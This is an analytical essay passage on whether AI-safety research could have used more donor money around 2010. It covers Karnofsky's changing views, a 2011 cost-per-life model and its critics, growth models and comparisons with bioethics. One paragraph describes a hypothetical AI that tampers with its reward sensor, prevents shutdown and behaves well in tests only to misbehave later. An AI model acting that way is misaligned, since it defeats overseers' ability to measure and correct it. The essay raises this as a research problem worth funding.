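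By early 2015 the conference in Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million had changed Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk. Open Philanthropy (2015) now called it "highly important and worthy of investment," but described the field as "relatively thin" and was unsure what would be left to fund after Musk's gift. Biosecurity remained its top priority and the area where it most wanted a full-time specialist. It thought several causes, including AI, did not yet suit such intensive work, because important questions were still open or it knew of too few giving opportunities.

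A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had defined a substantial commitment to a cause as readiness to spend $5 million to $30 million a year. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million, so this range was about 2.5 to 15 times their combined budget. A donor giving on that scale may see few opportunities in a field that could still easily use another $500,000.

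The 2015 report also considered whether it was too early to act. The largest dangers were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers who understood them better might do most of the important work and make early efforts redundant. But a research field can take many years to mature, and some people thought powerful AI might come much sooner. GiveWell cited the 300 applications to FLI as a reason to believe progress was possible. It had no comparable evidence in 2010, when nobody had asked academics to apply.

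The following year, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority. He wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, but that "my biggest reservation has been tractability," meaning the chance that work done now would reduce the risk at all. He had expected future AI to differ so much from existing systems that early technical research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because he now saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and because he had learned of technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever such AI arrived.

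One of these problems was how to stop an AI system from tampering with its own reward. A program that learns to play a video game by maximizing its score can't do much harm, but a far more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it could maximize its reward by altering the sensor that measures it and preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in every test and do this only later. A computer scientist could work on this problem without accepting everything SI believed about AGI, which made it much easier to fund than a search for people committed to Friendly AI.

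Karnofsky still saw "relatively little in the way of truly 'shovel-ready' giving opportunities." He expected most of the work to fall on his own senior staff, whose time was scarcer than Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's one AI grant of 2015, $1.2 million for the FLI competition, had already taken "significant time," according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. A large donor in 2010 would have had the same problem, with fewer experts to consult. The money a field can use depends partly on how many people the funder has to look for good projects, and an estimate based only on vacancies at SI and FHI would leave that out.

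But Karnofsky also believed that some of the existing organizations "have substantial room for more funding," and that much more useful work was possible than anyone was doing. He thus saw a shortage of groups for a foundation as rich as his to fund, as well as a shortage of money at the groups he already knew. His remarks about the lack of ready grants are fairly credible, because he was writing to justify a large investment in the cause and the remarks made that investment look harder to carry out.

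Other funders no longer seemed likely to crowd Karnofsky out. Musk was now putting his effort into OpenAI, a new AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale. Government agencies were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints.

Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well to talk, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky's staff had sought out skeptics but met fewer strong skeptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had never thought much about the risk, but seemed generally supportive of Karnofsky's plans. These conversations probably overstate researchers' support, because a few prominent people who Open Philanthropy thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk, and most academics are polite to a foundation that may soon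 fund their field.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky summarized how his views had changed since he started GiveWell. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details. He first heard about SI in 2007. The subject fascinated him, and he thought it deserved more serious attention. But he felt unqualified to judge SI's ideas, and nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that ideas so few people accepted were "probably that way for a reason," and that the right experts would have strong objections.

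He also thought that SI's staff overestimated their abilities. One reason, which he left out of his 2012 critique but mentioned in 2016, was that they seemed to see a real possibility of building an AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

Karnofsky began to doubt his assumption about the experts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no particular argument against SI. They weren't interested, or they were afraid of looking foolish if they talked about it. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message much like SI's, only clearer. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or dismiss it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and many of the book's points seemed to be new to people in the field. Karnofsky's best guess at what the experts knew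 and SI didn't had been his own argument about tools and agents, but no AI researcher he came across made that argument.

After the Puerto Rico conference, Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Like some journalists, he had mistakenly taken computer scientists' silence as reassurance.

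His correction strengthens the case for caring about AI risk in 2010, but it doesn't suggest that the field was any more able to use money. If there were no experts in 2015, there were none in 2010 either, so a donor had no existing discipline to expand. Everyone hired would have had to learn the subject from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others, or work it out alone.

Karnofsky's opinion of the people around SI changed too. In his early dealings with them, he had found some hard to work with, likely to fail at fairly achievable goals, and worse at running organizations than most people who do so. By 2016 he believed that effective altruists were the people most likely to have thought carefully about unusual causes, and Carl Shulman had particularly impressed him. By then he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he acknowledged that his social circle had played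 a minor part.

Third, he changed his mind about feedback. He had believed that people achieve useful things mainly by trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting, which SI could hardly do. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science convinced him that long-range bets with little feedback sometimes succeed. His examples were Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, two corporate laboratories that aimed for long-term results and faced little competition. But both belonged to large companies with experienced scientists, so they are better evidence for patience in general than for a large grant to SI.

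Karnofsky did not withdraw his 2012 judgment of SI as an organization. He wrote that MIRI had since addressed some of his criticisms, particularly about its lack of focus, which implies that he still thought they had been fair. He still believed that feedback is very valuable, that many effective altruists give it too little weight, and that it is unwise to back an idea just because it sounds logical and has no obvious flaw. He thought that people with little time to investigate could quite reasonably give to GiveWell's recommended charities rather than to anything so speculative.

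He also did not write that GiveWell should have funded SI in 2012. It didn't feel to him that he had been "mistaken", by which he meant that he should have changed his mind faster and easily could have. He acknowledged that other people had educated themselves better with a similar amount of time and effort, and he hoped to recognize the next such cause sooner.

Karnofsky's account holds up fairly well against the record from 2011. It needed checking because people are poor judges of whether their own past errors were reasonable, and he was by then asking others to trust his judgment with a great deal of money. The February interview shows that he accepted the risk and worried about the missing experts, and the emails to Tallinn show that he thought the work was too early. It is harder to tell which doubt mattered most, because he stressed tractability in his post announcing the new priority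 and the experts a few months later.

The table shows what each funder said about the three questions involved in a decision to give. A dash means the statements described above don't address that question.

| Funder | Was the risk important? | Were the recipients good? | Could they use more money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, around 2010 | – | – | A small sum had large leverage |
| Tallinn, 2011 | Yes, with a double-digit chance of disaster | Yes | SI had enough for its current work, but could expand its research |
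| Karnofsky, 2011 | Yes | Not convinced | Early theory would probably be useless |
| Berger, 2014 | Unsure, as most experts were not worried | – | Probably less than biosecurity or geoengineering |
| Karnofsky, 2014 | Yes | No well-resourced groups of the right kind existed | – |
| Open Philanthropy, early 2015 | Yes | – | Unclear, in a thin field that had just received $10 million |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Yes, extremely | MIRI had improved | Some groups could, but few large grants were ready |

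### Later reflections

Brief searches found no statement from 2021 to 2026 in which Karnofsky or Moskovitz discussed whether they should have funded AI safety earlier. One may well exist, and Tallinn or Coefficient Giving may also have addressed the question. The searches did find discussion of regret about other decisions. In an undated forum comment, Moskovitz regretted the time and energy that several causes had lost by depending on his and Tuna's foundation as their sole funder. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* raised the question of whether Karnofsky regretted a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

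Karnofsky has explained why GiveWell's early method left out causes like this one. When the journalist Ezra Klein (2021), in *Transcript*, suggested that GiveWell had looked for its keys only under the lamppost, Karnofsky answered that this is a sensible place to start if the lit area is large. GiveWell wanted charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to help more people with more money. Once he began working with Moskovitz and Tuna, he was advising one family instead of the general public, which made riskier projects possible. SI would have failed GiveWell's original test however well it was run, because nobody could prove that research on future AI would work. But GiveWell Labs had dropped those requirements by September 2011, so they don't explain the 2012 verdict.

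Yudkowsky gave a harsher explanation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had badly misjudged how soon advanced AI would come and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these beliefs had determined the funding. He asked readers to show him where he was wrong. If he is right, funders held money back because they underestimated how urgent the danger was, and their caution is weak evidence of how much money the field could have used.

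This may describe some later decisions, but it fits Karnofsky's refusal to fund SI in 2011 and 2012 poorly. At the time, he accepted that a 10 percent chance of AGI within 20 years was reasonable, but still thought SI was the wrong place for the money. Yudkowsky also has a stake in the question, since he founded SI.

Open Philanthropy has its own interest in how this history is told. In a review of its work in 2023, it credited its "early commitment to AI safety" with helping to raise awareness of the risks. It was early compared with most foundations, but its first AI grant came in 2015, at least eight years after Thiel began giving to SI and three years after Karnofsky advised donors to hold back. Karnofsky later narrowed his work to AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Someone in that position may be tempted to describe the field as unready before he arrived,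 because that makes the delay look prudent. He might equally exaggerate what early money could have done, because that makes the cause look more neglected.

Nearly all the surviving explanations come from people who ended up funding the field. A wealthy person who heard about SI in 2010 and thought it absurd had no reason to write about why they didn't give. Most potential donors probably never asked what SI would do with more money. The people who did explain their decisions had unusually high opinions of the cause, so weak recipients and a lack of projects were probably less common reasons for not giving than their accounts suggest.

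## Estimates of how much could have been spent well

A few of SI's supporters tried to calculate what more money would achieve. *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, proposed buying 100 papers on AI safety for $10 million and concluded that the field was "very far from the realm of diminishing returns." The estimate is extremely optimistic, but the post includes its formula and inputs, so readers can check it.

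### The 2011 model

The model assumes that one AI researcher, drawn at random, will have the insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. Some researchers already took it seriously, and others would do so only if a friend argued with them for years. The papers were aimed at researchers in between, who might change their minds if good journals published enough work on safety by enough different authors.

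Let A be the probability of an AI catastrophe, R the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would convince, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then lowers the risk by A × R / (100 × C). The post puts A at 10 percent, R at 30 percent and C at $100,000, so a dollar lowers the risk by three in a billion. With about 7 billion people alive, that is 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The post gives a little over two, evidently because of a tenfold arithmetic error.

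The writer found even the smaller figure suspiciously large. At 21 lives per dollar, cutting the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $33,000. AI Impacts later very roughly estimated that such a cut would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. That range is too wide to be much of a benchmark, but even its lower end is 33,000 times the cost implied by the 2011 model.

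The result depends mostly on A, for which the post gives no argument. One reader asked why A should be 10 percent rather than 0.000001 percent. The reader's figure would raise the estimated cost of saving a life from about five cents to about $476,000.

The formula also can't show whether returns diminish, because it divides the effect of 100 papers by 100 and so counts the last paper as much as the first. The claim about diminishing returns rests on a separate observation, that SI and everyone else lacked not only the money but also the staff and expertise to produce much research. Someone, probably the post's writer, added in a reply that the world also needed experts in Friendliness to whom a worried AGI developer could hand over a project, and that "the limiting resource there isn't money."

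### Yudkowsky's and Shulman's objections

Yudkowsky objected that worrying about safety doesn't make researchers able to build a Friendly AI. He argued that a design close to succeeding might be impossible to make safe, and its inventor would then have to give up or start again on a much harder problem. Someone less worried would succeed next. Persuading academics would therefore delay this only a little, and humanity would survive only if another team solved the harder problem in that time. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had believed the model, he would have put nearly all his effort into academia and public relations.

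He had an interest in the answer, because his preferred alternative was a research team of his own. Another reader replied that the main benefit of convincing academics would be getting them to work on Friendly AI themselves. Universities had far more clever people than SI would ever employ, and already had ways of paying them.

Shulman agreed that there was "a lot of room for more and better academic work," but thought the model overstated its value. Companies and armies in a race have reasons to cut corners, so a reckless project is more likely to finish first than it would be in a random draw. He called it "fairly heroic" to assume that careful researchers always succeed in making their AI safe. If safety turned out to be easy, any group able to build an AGI would probably take the precautions anyway, and the papers would have changed little. Shulman worked at SI but thought many of the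 same assumptions made its own plan for a Friendly AI team look better than it was, so his criticism is fairly disinterested.

A LessWrong user called GuySrinivasan estimated how much objections of this kind would matter. Rivals might have the same insight before a careful researcher could use it, which cut the value of the papers to about 9 percent. Most of the researchers who said they were convinced wouldn't act on it effectively, which cut the value again, to about 3 percent of what remained. Together these make the estimate roughly 350 times smaller. GuySrinivasan called the numbers crazy, and they are guesses, but dividing 21 lives per dollar by 350 still gives 0.06 lives per dollar, or about $17 per life.

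Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent would therefore still have wanted the papers after making all these corrections. The objections concern the value of a good paper and have little bearing on how many good papers the field could have produced, which depended mostly on how fast it could add people able to write them.

### A model of growth

Suppose a field has N researchers who cost c dollars a year each, and it can grow by a fraction g every year without its work getting worse. It can spend cN(1 + g)ᵗ dollars in year t, counting the first year as zero, and cN((1 + g)ᵀ − 1)/g dollars over the first T years.

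The inputs below are illustrative. About 15 people at SI and FHI did some research on AI risk in early 2011, counting visiting students and people who gave it a small part of their time. FHI priced a postdoc at $100,000 a year. The growth rate of 50 percent is a guess. The last column shows the room left for a new donor after subtracting the roughly $1 million a year that existing donors gave the two institutes.

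| Year | Researchers | Field can spend | Room for a new donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Second | 23 | $2.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Third | 34 | $3.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Fourth | 51 | $5.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Fifth | 76 | $7.6 million | $6.6 million |
| Sixth | 114 | $11.4 million | $10.4 million |

The field could have spent about $20 million over the first five years, of which a new donor could have supplied $14.8 million. Growth would have been so fast by then that the sixth year's budget would have been more than half the five-year total. Small changes in the growth rate, g, therefore change the estimate a great deal.

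| Researchers at the start | Cost of each | Yearly growth | First year | After five years | Total over first five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $100,000 | 50% | $1.5 million | $11.4 million | $19.8 million |
| 15 | $100,000 | 25% | $1.5 million | $4.6 million | $12.3 million |
| 15 | $100,000 | 100% | $1.5 million | $48.0 million | $46.5 million |
| 15 | $150,000 | 50% | $2.3 million | $17.1 million | $29.7 million |
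| 6 | $100,000 | 50% | $0.6 million | $4.6 million | $7.9 million |
| 6 | $100,000 | 25% | $0.6 million | $1.8 million | $4.9 million |

The rows with six researchers are closer to the actual amount of work, since the two institutes had the equivalent of four to eight full-time researchers.

Growth of 50 percent a year requires every two researchers to train one newcomer a year, and each newcomer to be ready to train others a year later. This is demanding in a subject without textbooks or courses. If newcomers need two years before they can train anyone, 15 researchers become 77 after five years instead of 114, and the five-year total falls from $19.8 million to $16.5 million.

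The record suggests that growth of 50 percent a year is too high for a single institute. FHI's staff grew by about 23 percent a year between 2014 and the pandemic, when it had more money than its faculty would let it spend. SI's spending grew by 43 percent a year from 2010 to 2012, but its research seems to have hardly grown. A field can grow faster than any of its institutes if people found new ones, so 25 percent a year is not an upper limit for the field.

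### Three sizes of grant

The next table compares three grants against these growth rates. It assumes the donor gives the same amount each year for five years and lets the recipients carry over unspent money. For the field of 15, it subtracts the $1 million from existing donors, as before. For the field of six, it subtracts only $600,000, the cost of the six researchers, because the institutes spent the rest on other things.

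| Field | Room for new money over five years | Share used of $1 million a year | Share used of $10 million a year | Share used of $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 researchers, 50% growth | $14.8 million | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| 15 researchers, 25% growth | $7.3 million | 100% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 6 researchers, 50% growth | $4.9 million | 98% | 10% | 1% |
| 6 researchers, 25% growth | $1.9 million | 38% | 4% | 0.4% |

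The field could have used $1 million a year under three of the four sets of assumptions, though not all of it at first. A sensible donor might have divided it like this:

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted support for FHI | $200,000 |
| Three postdocs | $300,000 |
| Three doctoral scholarships | $300,000 |
| A manager for SI and a yearly outside review of its research | $100,000 |
| Five commissioned papers, chosen by an open call | $100,000 |

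The support for FHI would have had an effect soonest, because FHI could have used it without hiring anyone. FHI would have needed months to recruit the postdocs, and the students would have started the following autumn. About half of the money would probably have gone unspent in the first year. A donor who insisted on spending it by December would have paid for whatever SI and FHI could expand at short notice, which in SI's case meant mostly outreach and rationality training.

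A large donor's ability to choose projects would also have helped. SI's 2010 fundraising appeal let people pay for particular papers, but only two papers received money that way, according to a comment on *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*. Most donations went to general funds. Small donors rarely have time to judge a research proposal, whereas someone giving $1 million a year could have hired an adviser to do it.

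With $10 million a year, the donor would have had $9 million left after paying for everything in the table. The obvious next step would have been an open competition for academics. The winners of the 2015 competition absorbed a little over $2 million a year, when the subject was far more respectable, so $2 million is a generous guess for 2010. These academics would have come with their own students and offices, and SI and FHI would not have had to train them. Leaving them out makes the growth model too pessimistic, though some of the winners would have relabeled their existing work.

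Endowed posts can use a lot of money without requiring many people. A post that costs $150,000 a year needs an endowment of $3.75 million if the endowment earns 4 percent after inflation. A permanent post would have offered the security that SI could not, and a chair at a good university would have given the subject some standing. But the university would have had to appoint one of very few candidates, perhaps for 30 years, when nobody knew what kind of AI would turn out to be dangerous. A professor appointed in 2010 to work on the logic of self-modifying programs might have had little to say about neural networks.

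One endowed post ($3.75 million), a $2 million competition and the first $1 million add up to $6.75 million of the $10 million grant, and the donor could have saved the rest. Only about $3.15 million would have paid for work in that year, because the endowment would have supported just $150,000 of work. That is at most a third of the grant, and it assumes the competition would have gone as well as it did in 2015.

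At FHI's cost per researcher, a grant of $100 million a year would have paid for 1,000 researchers. No plausible expansion comes near this. Even funding every applicant to FLI's 2015 competition would have cost about $35 million a year. If the field of 15 people had grown by 50 percent a year, it could have absorbed a new $100 million a year in 2021. At 25 percent, this would have taken until 2029.

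The donor would therefore have had to keep nearly all of the $100 million, in a foundation or in the kind of donor-advised fund that Karnofsky suggested. After five years, the fund would have held more than $400 million and could have paid out $16 million a year indefinitely at the same 4 percent. Saving the money would have been reasonable, and it might have reassured young researchers that there would be jobs later. But it would have meant waiting for the field to develop capacity, and it doesn't show that the field had spare capacity in 2010.

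### What happened to pay and jobs in other fields

The growth model treats the cost of a researcher as fixed, but a large donor can push it up. The economist Austan Goolsbee points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that most research spending is salaries, and that the number of scientists hardly responds to pay in the short run. When the American government spends more on research, a significant part of the increase goes to higher wages for existing researchers. The effect was particularly strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who worked on defense. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that a research dollar bought only 67 to 77 cents' worth of what people expected.

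Donations to AI safety would not have raised the pay of computer scientists in general, since even $10 million a year was a tiny part of what American companies and universities paid them. But they could have bid up the pay of the few people who already knew the subject. If SI, FHI and a new institute had all had money to spend, they would have competed for Shulman and paid more for the same amount of his work. Raising SI's lowest salaries might still have helped it keep staff, but further raises would have achieved little.

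A donor could avoid this bidding by recruiting people from other subjects, but that is expensive too. A 2018 draft of *The Elasticity of Science* estimates that to shift a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, a funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat the figure. The estimate comes from medical research, where a laboratory costs far more than a philosopher or a theoretical computer scientist, so it doesn't show that recruiting one researcher to AI safety would have cost $1 million.

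Kyle Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019) also compares applicants with equally good proposals who had different chances of winning because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the funder's goals, but both effects faded after four to five years. If academics who took AI safety grants in 2010 had behaved the same way, many would have returned to their old subjects by 2015. If a fifth of researchers left each year, a field that took on newcomers equal to 50 percent of its size would grow by only 30 percent a year, and its five-year spending would fall from $19.8 million to $13.6 million.

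Costs also rose when the NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the average new research grant rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, 59 percent before adjusting for inflation. The number of new grants rose by only 30 percent. Much of the new money therefore made individual projects more expensive. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that some of the larger grants may have paid for better research that a count of papers misses.

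Laboratories took on many more postdocs during the boom, but the number of scientists running them barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, the success rate of first-time applicants fell from 20.5 percent in 2003 to 14.7 percent in 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that a funder decide how many active researchers it wants in the long run and approach that number smoothly. They also suggest that each grant include some extra money for a reserve that universities could use to keep researchers on when budgets level off.

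This advice applies even more to a small field than to a large one. Unemployed biologists can look for work at drug companies, but in 2010 hardly anyone outside SI and FHI would have hired a specialist in Friendly AI. A donor who funded ten postdocs for two years and then lost interest might have left the field with a worse reputation among young academics than before. With the same money, the donor could have hired five people and kept enough in reserve to pay them for four years.

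The NIH is a poor guide in one respect, because it was already enormous, and a large system may run out of good projects sooner than a small one. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight studies of how research output changes with size. Both studies of whole countries mostly find increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles the number of papers or patents. The studies of universities have mixed results. This is consistent with individual institutions having an efficient size while the whole research system gains from growing. The review is incomplete, and it measures papers, citations and patents rather than useful knowledge. Still, it gives a donor with $10 million some reason to start a second or third group instead of making SI ten times larger.

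### How fast bioethics grew

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is the best example of a small field that took in money quickly. Muehlhauser, who had moved from SI to Open Philanthropy, describes it in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations and a government agency for the humanities paid for institutes, conferences and fellowships.

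The Kennedy Foundation gave $1,350,000 to set up an institute at Georgetown University in 1971, about $7 million in 2010 prices. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In the model, a field that starts with 15 people and grows by 50 percent a year has 51 after three years, fewer than this one bioethics institute reached from nothing. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, they come to very roughly $3 million to $7 million a year in 2010 prices, well above the $1 million grant and below the $10 million one.

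Bioethics had two advantages that AI safety lacked in 2010. Its founders could hire people who already had the right training. For example, a theologian who had taught ethics for 20 years could start writing about transplants immediately. There was also demand from courts and government commissions, which wanted advice on medical ethics, and from medical schools, which wanted teachers. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84 percent did. Nobody was legislating about AGI in 2010, and no computer science department needed someone to teach its dangers. A donor who funded 55 doctoral students in AI safety would have had to keep funding them after they graduated.

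Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways of building a field, such as workshops, professorships and open calls for proposals, often work. He warns that he only read or skimmed a few histories of each field, and that the funders of bioethics were lucky. He was also writing for a foundation that was about to use these methods for AI safety. But his cases include failures, and he chose them partly because they resembled AI safety, so they are more relevant than a list of famous successes.

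### Whether money would have created its own capacity

The strongest reason to doubt all these estimates is that they take the field's size and growth rate as given, when a donor could have changed both. There were so few researchers in 2010 partly because there were so few jobs, and the Kennedy Institute opened before there was an established supply of bioethicists. On this view, a calculation that starts from 15 people treats a result of scarce funding as a limit on what funding could do.

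In the model, 15 researchers growing at 25 percent a year become about 140 after ten years, who cost $14 million a year. At 50 percent they become 865 and cost $86 million. If an extra $1 million a year for scholarships, supervisors and workshops could have raised growth from the lower rate to the higher one, it would have been an excellent investment even with mediocre early research. The money would also have been worth more in 2010 than in 2015, because the newcomers would have had five more years to train others.

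This is a good argument for spending early on training, but a weaker one for spending a great deal, because somebody has to do the training. At $100,000 a person, an extra $9 million in one year would have paid for 90 newcomers. If five people at SI and FHI could have supervised them, each would have had 18 students, and Bostrom would not have had time to write *Superintelligence*. The donor could have sent the newcomers to supervisors in ordinary computer science or philosophy departments, but these supervisors would mostly have steered them towards the supervisors' own fields.

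The share of newcomers who become good researchers also affects how fast the field grows. Suppose that share is 40 percent, in line with Shulman's guess about FHI's recruits, and that only good researchers can train others. If the field hires one newcomer a year for every two good researchers, the number of good researchers grows by 20 percent a year, rather than the 50 percent it would if every newcomer became good. After five years the field has hired 56 people and has 37 good researchers, including the original 15. The donor has also paid for 34 people who did little for the field, and some of them might by then sit on its hiring committees.

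A new field can make up for a shortage of experienced people if its problems are easy to start on. In law and economics, another of Muehlhauser's cases, scholars applied existing economic tools to one branch of law after another. Douglas Baird, later the dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that a major law review accepted four days after he had the idea. Foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject between 1985 and 1989, or about $900,000 a year, and programs spread through the leading law schools. AI safety in 2010 had just as little competition, but newcomers had no equivalent tools, and SI had not yet written down the problems it wanted them to solve.

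More money could also have made the field smaller. Shulman warned in 2011 that bad, well-publicized work can harm a young field's reputation and deter outsiders from joining. Muehlhauser thinks this may have happened to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and to molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much science, and spoke dismissively of the scientists whose help they needed. According to one cryonicist, researchers who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful.

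SI had some of the same habits, and one reader of the 2011 post thought it had mostly ruined its relations with other AGI projects by campaigning against them. If SI had spent $5 million on publicity in 2010, it could have reached many more potential recruits, but it could also have confirmed the opinion of academics who already thought it was full of cranks. Spending the same sum quietly on postdocs at Oxford and students at ordinary universities would have carried much less of this risk but taken several years to show any result.
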